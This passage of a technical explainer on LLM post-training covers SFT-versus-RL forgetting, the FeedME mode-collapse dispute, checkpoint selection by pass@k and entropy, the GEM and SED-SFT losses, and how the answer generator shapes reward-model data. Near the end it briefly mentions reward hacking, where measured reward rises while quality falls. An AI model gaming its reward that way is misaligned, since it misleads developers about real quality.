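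In the small experiment, the researchers could also choose the SFT labels that required the least change to the network. The network had to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so many sets of labels were equally correct. With the labels chosen this way, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. These results suggest that the SFT loss itself is not the cause of the extra forgetting.

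This evidence favours selected samples over demonstrations as training targets when a starting policy must keep its general abilities. But it comes from models that had already been through instruction tuning, while the first SFT stage starts from a pretrained model. Most such stages also use a fixed set of answers rather than fresh samples at every step. Finally, every correct answer in these tasks received the same reward, whereas people prefer some correct answers to others. In the serendipity example, the closest model that always writes a sentence would write the clumsy one 71% of the time.

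### A defence of ordinary SFT

Critics have also argued that SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning generalises. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of this apparent weakness to the data. They trained models on an arithmetic card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. When a new prompt replaced these words with letters, models trained on answers alone failed completely.

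The models had not lost the ability to solve the puzzle. The researchers gave them prompts with numbered moves but scored their answers by the original words, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time. It had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training. Using different names for the moves in each training example fixed this, and adding worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles:

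| Training of the Qwen model | Original puzzle | Moves named by letters | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 35% |
| SFT on answers, with varied names | 91% | 92% | 33% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, with varied names | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning after a short SFT stage | 90% | 76% | 36% |

Across both games and two models, SFT with varied prompts and reasoning beat reinforcement learning on every version except a card game with five cards instead of four. The worked reasoning came from a stronger model that the researchers had trained on the same games with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 of its answers per question and kept the correct ones. The SFT models therefore benefited from another model's reinforcement learning, so the comparison is stronger evidence that good data helps than that reinforcement learning can be avoided.

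Lin and colleagues tested new versions of the training tasks and did not measure the loss of unrelated abilities, so their results don't contradict those of Shenfeld and colleagues. They also tried adding a penalty during SFT for moving away from the original model. This helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did. A fine-tuned model can stay close to the original and still learn to ignore part of the prompt.

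### Was RLHF to blame for repetitive answers?

If SFT can pass on what another model gained from reinforcement learning, it can also pass on that model's faults. This complicates a dispute about text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered through its API. Users noticed that it often gave nearly the same answer each time they repeated a prompt, even when many answers were possible. They called this mode collapse, and a widely discussed online essay attributed it to RLHF in its title.

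The essay's author, like many others, had assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained as the InstructGPT paper describes. But OpenAI had written in a side note to its InstructGPT announcement that the models available to customers used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method. After learning that this method was not RLHF, the author published a correction and removed RLHF from the essay's title. The observations of repetitive answers still stood, and the author noted that some models trained with reinforcement learning had behaved similarly.

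OpenAI then published an index of its models that identified the method as FeedME, which was SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model-written samples that labelers had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI had used FeedME for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and reinforcement learning with a reward model for text-davinci-003. With FeedME, OpenAI thus fine-tuned on preferred answers to make a finished product, without training a reward model or policy afterwards.

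The correction did not show that SFT had caused the collapse. Asked which models had produced the top-rated samples, Jan Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few, if any, from pretrained models. He did not say how those earlier models had been trained. Some may have been through RLHF, so FeedME could have reproduced a behavior that reinforcement learning had created. Others may have been trained only on demonstrations or through an earlier round of FeedME.

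The labelers could also have caused some of the narrowing. As in the serendipity example, an answer may be common among the top-rated samples either because people liked it or because the earlier models wrote it often, so the samples alone can't show whether the labelers contributed. The fine-tuning itself may have narrowed the answers further. This would be the case if, for example, 90% of the top-rated stories ended happily but 99% of the fine-tuned model's stories did.

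Participants in the discussion suggested comparing the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. One of them pointed out that this would not show what caused any difference in output diversity, because outsiders did not know what data the models had been trained on or which models had written it. A better test would be to train copies of one pretrained model by different methods on answers of known origin, then measure output diversity in both the trained copies and the models that wrote the answers.

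## How long should the stage run, and which checkpoint should go forward?

Two early projects chose very different training lengths. OpenAI used 16 epochs, or passes over the demonstrations, to train the SFT models it evaluated for InstructGPT. DeepMind trained GopherCite on approved answers for 60 steps of 128 examples, which it describes as slightly less than one epoch. Counting repeats, this comes to about 204,000 training examples for the InstructGPT models and 7,680 for GopherCite.

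For both teams, the loss on answers held out of training stopped improving after roughly one epoch. Menick and colleagues stopped training there, but Ouyang and colleagues continued even as the loss got worse, because reward-model scores and human ratings of the answers were still rising.

### Why answers can improve while the loss gets worse

Validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to a particular held-out answer, whereas people rate the answers the model writes itself. A model can write well while giving little probability to someone else's wording.

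Suppose people answer the serendipity prompt with one of two good sentences, each half the time. Early in training, a model gives each good sentence a probability of 0.4 and a bad answer 0.2. Later, it gives one good sentence 0.9, the other 0.08 and the bad answer 0.02. The share of good answers has risen from 80% to 98%, but the average loss has also risen, from 0.92 to 1.32, because the model now gives half of the held-out answers a probability of only 0.08. If OpenAI wanted the model whose typical answer people liked best, it was reasonable to ignore the loss.

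Menick and colleagues instead wanted this stage to teach the model to quote its sources in the right format, but otherwise to keep it close to the pretrained model and preserve its entropy, the variety in its predictions. They needed that variety because the finished system could sample up to 64 answers and show the one that a reward model scored highest. On short factual questions, raters found a single answer from the SFT model both plausible and supported 50% of the time, and the best of 64 answers 80% of the time. The policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 61% with a single answer and 75% with the best of 64. On longer explanations, the policy did better even with selection, scoring 67% with the best of 16 against the SFT model's 58% with the best of 64. The margins of error were about 7 points. These results show that a lightly trained model can be a strong source of candidates,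 but not that more training would have made it a worse one.

The two projects were closer in how they started reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's policy began from a separate SFT model trained for two epochs rather than 16. Ouyang and colleagues tried one and two epochs, with different amounts of pretraining text mixed in. Only the mixture with 10% pretraining text stood out, and the final policy did not seem sensitive to these choices. So InstructGPT is weak evidence for starting reinforcement learning from a heavily trained model.

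### Can a reward model choose the SFT model?

Ouyang and colleagues picked their final SFT models by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. This method is partly circular, because the reward model used to choose among SFT models was itself trained mostly on comparisons of SFT models' answers.

A developer can still follow the steps in order by using an early SFT model to collect comparisons and the resulting reward model to choose a later one. But the two models may share a weakness. If the SFT model is poor at detecting wrong dates, a reward model built from it may miss them too, and so favour a fluent checkpoint that gets dates wrong. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model would then reward the same mistake again.

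In InstructGPT, the overlap was mainly in the training answers, since the final reward model did not start from an SFT model. Human ratings also improved with more epochs, which independently supports the choice. GopherCite's stopping rule did not need a reward model, and its reward model started from a pretrained network with 7 billion parameters.

Even an accurate reward model would be a poor measure of variety, because a language model can earn the highest average score by repeating one answer each time it is given the same prompt.

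### What predicts the result after reinforcement learning?

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test, reported in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and compared scores on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. The rewards came from checking final answers, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rather than from human preferences.

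For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. A better SFT model usually led to a better final model, but there were many exceptions, often caused by repeated epochs. In one comparison, eight epochs gave a higher score after SFT than two on the same data, but a visibly lower score after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's results after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, but its results after reinforcement learning levelled off after two. In another test, a Llama model trained on varied examples without repetition was 5% behind after SFT and 5.94% ahead after reinforcement learning.

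With the same amount of computation, two epochs on half of the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Some repetition helped, and the damage came from continuing too long. Choosing only the shortest examples had a similar effect to excessive repetition, often raising the SFT score but lowering the score after reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. One was the validation loss that InstructGPT's developers had set aside. The other was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they sampled $n$ answers, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated

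$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 8 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is only 3%, but pass@64 is 90%. Reinforcement learning can work with such a problem because the model will sometimes solve it.

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking by results after reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

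| What differed between the SFT models | Starting model | pass@1 | Validation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama, 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral, 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples they trained on | Llama, 8B | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Which examples they trained on | Mistral, 12B | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

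Validation loss can only compare models that share a validation set, so it can't rank models trained on different kinds of data. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. The researchers left a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model out of these calculations because most versions of it ended up with similar scores, regardless of how much SFT had improved them. The choice of checkpoint seems to have mattered less for that model.

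OpenAI's finding about validation loss is compatible with this one, because reward-model scores predicted how much people would like the SFT model, while validation loss predicted how good a later stage could make it. But Kang and colleagues' results may not carry over to RLHF. They used no KL penalty, whereas RLHF usually uses one to keep the policy close to the SFT model, so a narrow SFT model could do more harm there. On the other hand, a reward model gives graded scores and can score one flawed answer above another, which lets a policy learn even from prompts on which it never fully succeeds.

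### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Smaller studies have found the same reversal on other tasks. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens and began reinforcement learning after one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model started with lower rewards but learned faster and finished with the highest rewards. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics for signal processing, and the last SFT checkpoint led to noticeably worse accuracy than an earlier one. The paper attributes this to over-concentrated outputs and uses an intermediate checkpoint in all later experiments.

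*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measures that concentration directly, on programming problems. Among checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, those with higher entropy before reinforcement learning tended to do better afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.69), while those with higher pass@1 tended to do worse (−0.75). The most heavily trained checkpoints peaked after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 250 for the least trained. These results use pass@10 as the final measure, which favours variety, so they may overstate the harm of heavy training for someone who wants one good answer. In another of the paper's experiments, the checkpoints ranked in the same order before and after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the difference to whether entropy had collapsed.

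Too little SFT can be just as bad. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares checkpoints saved between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. Results after reinforcement learning rose sharply once SFT had reached about 2,000 steps, although the SFT model's own scores had improved only moderately. The model remained easy to improve even when it fitted the SFT data closely. The reinforcement learning task required combining skills that SFT had taught separately, so an early checkpoint may have lacked those skills.

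No single number of epochs will suit every project, because an epoch over 1,000 examples is much less training than an epoch over two million, and a pretrained model has more to learn than one that already follows instructions. Saving several checkpoints and testing what each can still produce is more useful than relying on a fixed number.

### How cross-entropy narrows a model's output

At each position in a target answer, the SFT loss rewards one token and treats every alternative as wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe this as a flow from all other tokens to the target. Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the third is the target. A training step changes their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, in proportion to

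$$(-0.4,\; -0.3,\; +0.8,\; -0.1)$$

Training on one word pushes down every alternative in proportion to its probability, even if the alternative is sensible. In a sentence that begins "I like", training on "coffee" also makes "tea" less likely. This pressure continues after "coffee" has become the most likely word and disappears only when the probability of "coffee" reaches 1.

With enough examples, this would not matter, because other people's answers would contain "tea" and the model would learn how often each word occurs. But an SFT set usually has one answer per prompt, and after 16 epochs the model has seen that answer 16 times. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting alternatives it learned in pretraining. They note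 that people often assert this narrowing but have seldom tested it formally. Their tests on nine models from several families confirm it.

### GEM: easing off once the model has learned the answer

Li and colleagues propose a different loss, called GEM, that puts less pressure on the alternatives. It first makes a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, in which likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less so:

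$$q_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_m p_m^{1/\beta}}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $\beta$ sets the amount of sharpening. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. For a target token $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = \sum_j q_j \log p_j - \log p_i$$

The training code treats $q$ as fixed when calculating the update. The target's logit then rises in proportion to $1 - q_i$, and the logit of each alternative falls in proportion to $q_j$. Ordinary SFT uses $p$ instead of $q$.

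With $\beta = 0.7$, the value in the main experiments, the changes in the four-token example become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The model learns the target about as fast as before, but the rarest token's logit falls by less. The difference grows as training continues. Once the target has a probability of 0.9 and the alternatives have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, ordinary SFT raises the target's logit by 0.1. GEM raises it by only about 0.03, because the sharpened copy already gives the target a probability close to 1.

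Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three epochs with either GEM or the ordinary loss. The output had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the ordinary loss. The two models were about equally likely to solve a programming problem in one attempt (32.6% with GEM and 32.7% without), but in 100 attempts the GEM model solved 82.5% of problems and the other solved 75.5%. GEM also reduced forgetting, as scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points without it.

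Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM's gradient is the same as that of ordinary cross-entropy applied to the sharpened copy of the model. This makes GEM easier to implement. It also shows that GEM trains the sharpened copy to match the data, so the model itself should be flatter than the data. If 90% of the training answers use one word and 10% another, a model that fitted GEM perfectly at $\beta = 0.7$ would use them 82% and 18% of the time. A perfectly trained ordinary model would give the same split when sampled at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities. The two methods can differ in practice because SFT stops long before a perfect fit. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss builds on GEM by giving extra weight to target tokens that still have low probability under the model.

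### SED-SFT: encouraging variety only where there is a choice

More variety isn't always useful. When a solution has reached "5 × 3 =", the next token should be 15. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore encourage variety only at positions where the model sees several plausible continuations. Their loss for a target token with probability $p$ is

$$L = -\log p + M\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

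The switch $M$ is 1 if the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the best setting, the threshold turns the extra term off at 70% of positions. At the weight Chen and colleagues used, the complete loss is still lowest at $p = 1$, so the term slows the concentration without reversing it, although they describe it as pushing $p$ towards one half. At $p = 0.9$, the term leaves about 28% of the ordinary upward pressure, roughly what GEM leaves in the example above.

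They fine-tuned two models with each of several losses, then trained all the resulting models with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. DFT, from *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability.

| SFT loss | Qwen 7B, after SFT | Qwen 7B, after RL | Llama 3B, after SFT | Llama 3B, after RL |
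|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.33 | 56.00 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
| GEM | 40.89 | 55.46 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
| DFT | 54.24 | 55.36 | 25.43 | 30.95 |
| SED-SFT | 42.29 | 57.20 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

After reinforcement learning, SED-SFT scored 1.20 points higher than cross-entropy on the Qwen model and 2.06 points higher on the Llama model, although it had scored slightly lower on both beforehand. DFT's SFT score was especially misleading, since DFT was far ahead before reinforcement learning and last afterwards.

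GEM's results fit this explanation less well. Its answers were more varied than the cross-entropy model's, yet it finished lower on both starting models. Variety alone evidently isn't enough, and some of GEM's extra variety may have been mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower results to GEM's failure to distinguish tokens that have real alternatives from tokens that don't.

SED-SFT's gains look fragile. When the extra term was off at 50% or 80% of positions instead of 70%, the Llama model's lead over cross-entropy shrank from 2.06 points to less than 0.1. At 20%, the model did worse than cross-entropy. Two of the eight benchmarks accounted for more than half of the 2.06 points. Without repeated training runs, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence for changing the loss, and saving an earlier checkpoint takes much less work.

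### A worked choice between two checkpoints

In this invented example, a developer tests two checkpoints from the same SFT run on 100 mathematics questions. The late checkpoint solves 50 of the questions in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 50. The early checkpoint solves the same 50 in 60% of attempts and another 30 in 10%, but never solves the last 20.

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
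|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 33% | 45% |
| pass@64 | 80% | 50% |
| Groups of 16 answers with both right and wrong ones | 74% | 41% |

The late checkpoint is better if the SFT model is the finished product and users see one answer. If reinforcement learning with checkable answers comes next, the early checkpoint is a more promising starting point because it produces nearly twice as many of the mixed groups that a policy can learn from. If reinforcement learning can only make a model reliable on questions it already sometimes solves, the late checkpoint can rise from 45% to 50% at most, while the early one can rise from 33% to 80%. The early checkpoint would pass that 50% ceiling by gaining more than 17 of its possible 47 points.

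A very short run might not get that far, and researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can find solutions that the starting model never samples. A brief trial from each checkpoint wouldn't settle which one to use, since Kang and colleagues caution that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

For RLHF, the developer would also need to define success, because a poem or a piece of advice has no answer key. A reward model could score the samples, but that would bring back the circularity in InstructGPT's method. People could instead mark each answer as acceptable or not. Judging 64 answers to each of 100 prompts would take 6,400 judgements per checkpoint, but a smaller test may be enough. Eight answers per prompt would take 800. If acceptable answers were as common as correct ones are in this example, the expected pass@8 would be 67% for the early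 checkpoint and 50% for the late one.

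## How does the generator shape the comparison data?

The checkpoint that starts reinforcement learning may also generate the answers that people compare. The variety of its answers then also affects the reward model, which can learn only from differences among the answers that labelers saw.

### Traits that seldom vary

The reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun show what follows for a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The gap is then

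$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \eta^\top\big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

With a linear reward model, training is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If both answers open with a compliment, the compliments cancel, and the labeler's choice gives no evidence about whether people like them. A neural reward model will still score answers with traits it has no evidence about, but those scores are extrapolated from other traits.

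Suppose that a trait appears in a share $q$ of the generator's answers, independently from sample to sample. Among four answers to one prompt, the chance that some have the trait and others don't is

$$1 - (1-q)^4 - q^4$$

InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts. If the generator writes four answers to each of that many prompts, a trait found in 1% of answers will appear in some but not all of the answers to about 1,300 prompts. For a trait found in 0.01% of answers, the number is about 13. Each set of four answers gives six comparisons, and three of them involve the trait when one answer has it. The more common trait is therefore involved in roughly 3,900 of the 198,000 comparisons, and the rarer one in about 40.

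If answers with the trait win 60% of their comparisons, 3,900 comparisons are enough to show the preference. With only 40, the sampling error is at least 8 percentage points, so labelers could easily appear indifferent. The formula is symmetrical, so a trait found in 99.99% of answers varies within only 13 prompts, the same number as a trait found in 0.01%. Labelers therefore have almost no chance to reject a trait that appears in nearly all of the generator's answers.

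Reinforcement learning can make a rare trait common. Suppose the reward model, for lack of evidence, scores answers with such a trait 0.2 points too high. With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy multiplies the trait's odds by $e^{0.2/0.02}$, or about 22,000. A trait that appeared once in 10,000 answers would then appear in 69% of them. An error of 0.1 points would raise its frequency to only 1.5%. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, because at the starting rate the policy would produce only about 26 such answers in InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes.

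### Which pairs are worth judging?

Let $d$ be the gap between two answers' true scores and $p = \sigma(d)$ the chance that people prefer the first. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows an estimate. For the weights in the regression above, it is

$$I(\eta) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top, \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$$

The first factor, $p(1-p)$, is largest when people are evenly split, and the second grows as the answers become more different. Two near-copies split people evenly but have no differences the reward model could learn from. A good sentence and a string of gibberish differ in many ways, but everyone would choose the sentence. The best pairs differ a lot but are about equally good overall. For the serendipity prompt, one answer might be short and exact while the other is charming but stretches the word's meaning, so a labeler's choice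 shows how people weigh one quality against another.

If two answers differ in only one trait, no other trait can offset that difference, so a larger difference makes the choice more lopsided. Comparisons give the most information about the trait's weight when people pick the better answer about 92% of the time. Choosing the most evenly matched pairs is therefore good advice only among pairs that differ by similar amounts.

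Mistakes by labelers change the calculation. If they reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, the first answer wins with probability $p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, and the information about the score gap falls to

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{p'(1-p')}$$

| Gap in score | Chance that the better answer wins | Information | Information with 10% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
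| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Random labeling mistakes do the most harm when one answer is much better than the other, because the few labels favoring the worse answer could easily be errors. A bias that labelers share does more harm when the answers are close in quality. For example, if labelers rate longer answers half a point too high, the longer answer wins 62% of evenly matched pairs instead of 50%, but a longer answer that is four points worse wins only 3% of the time instead of 2%. A reward model trained on close pairs may therefore learn the labelers' bias.

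In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, labelers chose among four answers from one policy, and the answers were often similar. On sentiment and Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries.

InstructGPT's developers dropped ties, so tied comparisons cost money but added nothing to training. If half of evenly matched comparisons end in a tie, each comparison yields 0.125 units of information on average, less than the 0.157 from a pair with a one-point gap that ties 20% of the time. A tie shows that two scores are close, so a loss that used ties could recover some of the lost information.

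A reward model's accuracy matters most among the answers it ranks highly, since the policy will mostly write those. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a reward equal to an answer's rank $u$ among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The optimal policy gives each answer a weight of $e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of its answers come from the tenth that the reward model ranks highest, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. A reward model that correctly orders only the best 10% of answers, and misjudges the rest, can still lead to a nearly optimal policy once the policy has moved moderately far from the starting model. Comparisons between two very good answers are therefore especially useful, but a weak generator seldom supplies them.

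### How can a developer change the pairs?

The sampling temperature $T$ is the easiest setting to change. The code divides the model's logits by $T$ before choosing a token, so a low temperature favours likely tokens. For example, whether an answer opens with an apology might depend on a single choice between two tokens. A model that apologises 1% of the time at $T = 1$ would then do so 0.14% of the time at 0.7 and 0.01% at 0.5. Halving the temperature would reduce the number of prompts with any variation in this trait from 1,300 to about 13. Ziegler and colleagues sampled news summaries at 0.5 and everything else at 0.7 to improve the quality of the samples. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would increase apologies to 4.5%, but mistakes would also become more common, and labelers would spend more time rejecting nonsense.

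A developer can also combine answers from several checkpoints. To track progress, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labelers two answers from the original model and two from the current policy, and added the results to the reward model's training data. The policy's answers may all share the habits it has acquired, so comparing them with answers from the original model helps show whether people like those habits.

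Using several models to generate answers adds styles and knowledge that one model would not produce at any temperature. However, the reward model can then use signs of which model wrote an answer as a shortcut for judging its quality. If a strong model usually wins and usually writes bullet points, the reward model may learn to favour bullet points even if nobody cares about them. Comparing two answers from the same model helps, because its use of bullet points can vary while its ability stays the same.

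Editing one answer to produce its competitor gives the most control. Changing "fortunate" to "unfortunate" in the sentence about Margaret and Tom keeps the style but contradicts the definition, so a labeler choosing between the two versions is judging meaning. Edits also solve the problem of rare traits, since 1,000 edited pairs would contain 25 times as many comparisons of the rarer trait as random sampling did. OpenAI suggested asking labelers for a correction instead of a comparison, because people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real. The original and its correction could then be used as a comparison pair. But if corrected answers are usually longer, the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers.

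### Do labelers need answers from the current policy?

As reinforcement learning proceeds, the policy's answers may stop resembling the ones people compared. With offline collection, all comparisons use answers from the starting model. With online collection, the developer gathers comparisons of the current policy's answers during training and updates the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline data collection using equal numbers of labels. On the style tasks, labelers had no clear preference between the resulting policies, choosing the online policy's continuations 50% of the time for positive sentiment and 52% for description. On summaries, they preferred the online policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

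The size of this advantage is uncertain. Average ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with human-written summaries, were 28.7 online and 25.6 offline for news, but 11.2 and 11.1 for Reddit. The researchers warned that even the difference for news might be largely noise. In the same experiments, a Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that results could vary considerably. The contrast with the style tasks is still plausible, since those needed little data and the starting model could already write cheerful or vivid text.

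Online collection improved the coverage of the comparisons by using fresh answers, but it was also hard to run. A bug in the reward model, the policy or the labeling service could stop the other two. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which made them harder to check, and the developers sometimes discovered that a labeler was unreliable only after training on that person's choices. They partly blamed these conditions for not noticing that labelers were rewarding copied sentences. OpenAI recommended collecting labels in batches instead. People judge a large set of answers, the developer trains on them with the reward model fixed, and the new policy writes the next set.

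In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic similarly collected comparisons first from their initial models, then from answers selected by early reward models, and finally from policies that they updated about once a week. The updated policies added more answers that the reward models rated highly, and crowdworkers preferred the assistants trained with this data. The researchers also ran an experiment with the amount of data held constant, to rule out the possibility that more comparisons had caused the improvement, and they report that it strengthened their conclusion.

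The instructions to crowdworkers also affected the range of answers. In conversations about helpfulness, people chose the better reply at each turn, so the conversations tended to improve. When trying to provoke harm, they chose the worse reply, and the conversations deteriorated. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A reward model trained on these harmful conversations may learn which of two harmful replies is worse without learning what an excellent refusal looks like.

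New human labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes giving old comparisons new weights. For a pair written by the original model $\pi_1$, the weight under the current policy $\pi_i$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

Pairs that the current policy is likely to write therefore count for more when the developer retrains the reward model. The correction needs no new labels, but it can't add evidence about answers that nobody compared. If a trait's frequency has risen from 0.01% to 50%, the 40 comparisons in the earlier example, including any mistaken ones, would each count about 2,500 times as much as before.

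Much of the other research on "on-policy data" concerns the different question of whether the policy should train on its own current answers when an existing reward model can score them. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on fixed comparisons in which the preferred answers had certain lengths, then varied the age of the answers used in each step of reinforcement learning. Newer answers led to faster progress when the shortest answer was best, since the starting model seldom wrote very short ones. When the best length was close to the starting model's average, the age of the answers made little difference.

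In another version, the researchers cut 95% of the answers in the comparisons to much shorter lengths, so most looked unlike the starting model's. Newer policy samples helped even more here, although no one collected new comparisons. A fixed reward model can therefore guide a policy towards answers unlike the starting model's if its comparisons already include such answers. But length is an unusually simple trait, and a reward model that extrapolates well about length may not do so about truthfulness.

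### Would a stronger model's answers make better comparisons?

A stronger model can supply the excellent answers that the policy rarely writes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three reward models with the same method on different answers to 5,000 medical prompts. The first set of comparisons used answers from the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the second used answers from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third combined both sets. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair and also judged the finished policies against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the starting model. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark based on criteria written by experts.

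| Writer of the compared answers | Policy's win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Gemini's answers alone produced the worst policy by both win rate and HealthBench score. Adding them to the starting model's answers improved the win rate but left the HealthBench score almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues infer that the reward model learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 favoured, rather than better medicine, from the extra comparisons. The combined set also had twice as many comparisons, so its higher win rate may reflect quantity. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 2 points on each difference in win rate. The test also covered only one domain and used no human labels. It is still one of the more direct tests available, because the policy's training stayed the same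 while the generator changed.

The result may depend on scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that other projects have trained good reward models on answers from many other models, but with up to 20 million examples. One of those projects produced the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which includes the reward model used for Rufus-Air. In a dataset of a few thousand comparisons, the quirks of individual models are less likely to average out.

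Other evidence favours testing a reward model on the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared reward models by their accuracy on pairs from the initial policy and on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers by various models. Training the policy with reward models that were accurate only on UltraFeedback worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while quality falls. However, accuracy alone did not predict how much the reward would increase. The variance of the scores across the policy's answers was a much better predictor, because a reward model that ranks answers correctly but scores them nearly equally gives only a weak signal.

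A mismatch in prompts may also matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that policies did much worse after reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy were trained on different collections of prompts. Different collections usually also contain answers by different models, so this result does not isolate the effect of the generator. The paper found a similar drop when the policy and the reward model started from different models.

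Changing the form of the reward model could make it less dependent on the generators that produced its training answers. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to name the better of two answers, in some versions after written reasoning. On data like its training set, it was about as accurate as a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, at 73% to 74%. They report that it outperformed the Bradley–Terry model by 10% to 45% on unfamiliar tasks. They tested the accuracy of these judgements, but not the quality of a policy trained on them.

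Zhang and colleagues used stronger answers to improve each prompt's rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead of training a reward model on comparisons. GPT-4.1 examined pairs of answers and revised the rubric. Another model checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one answer met.

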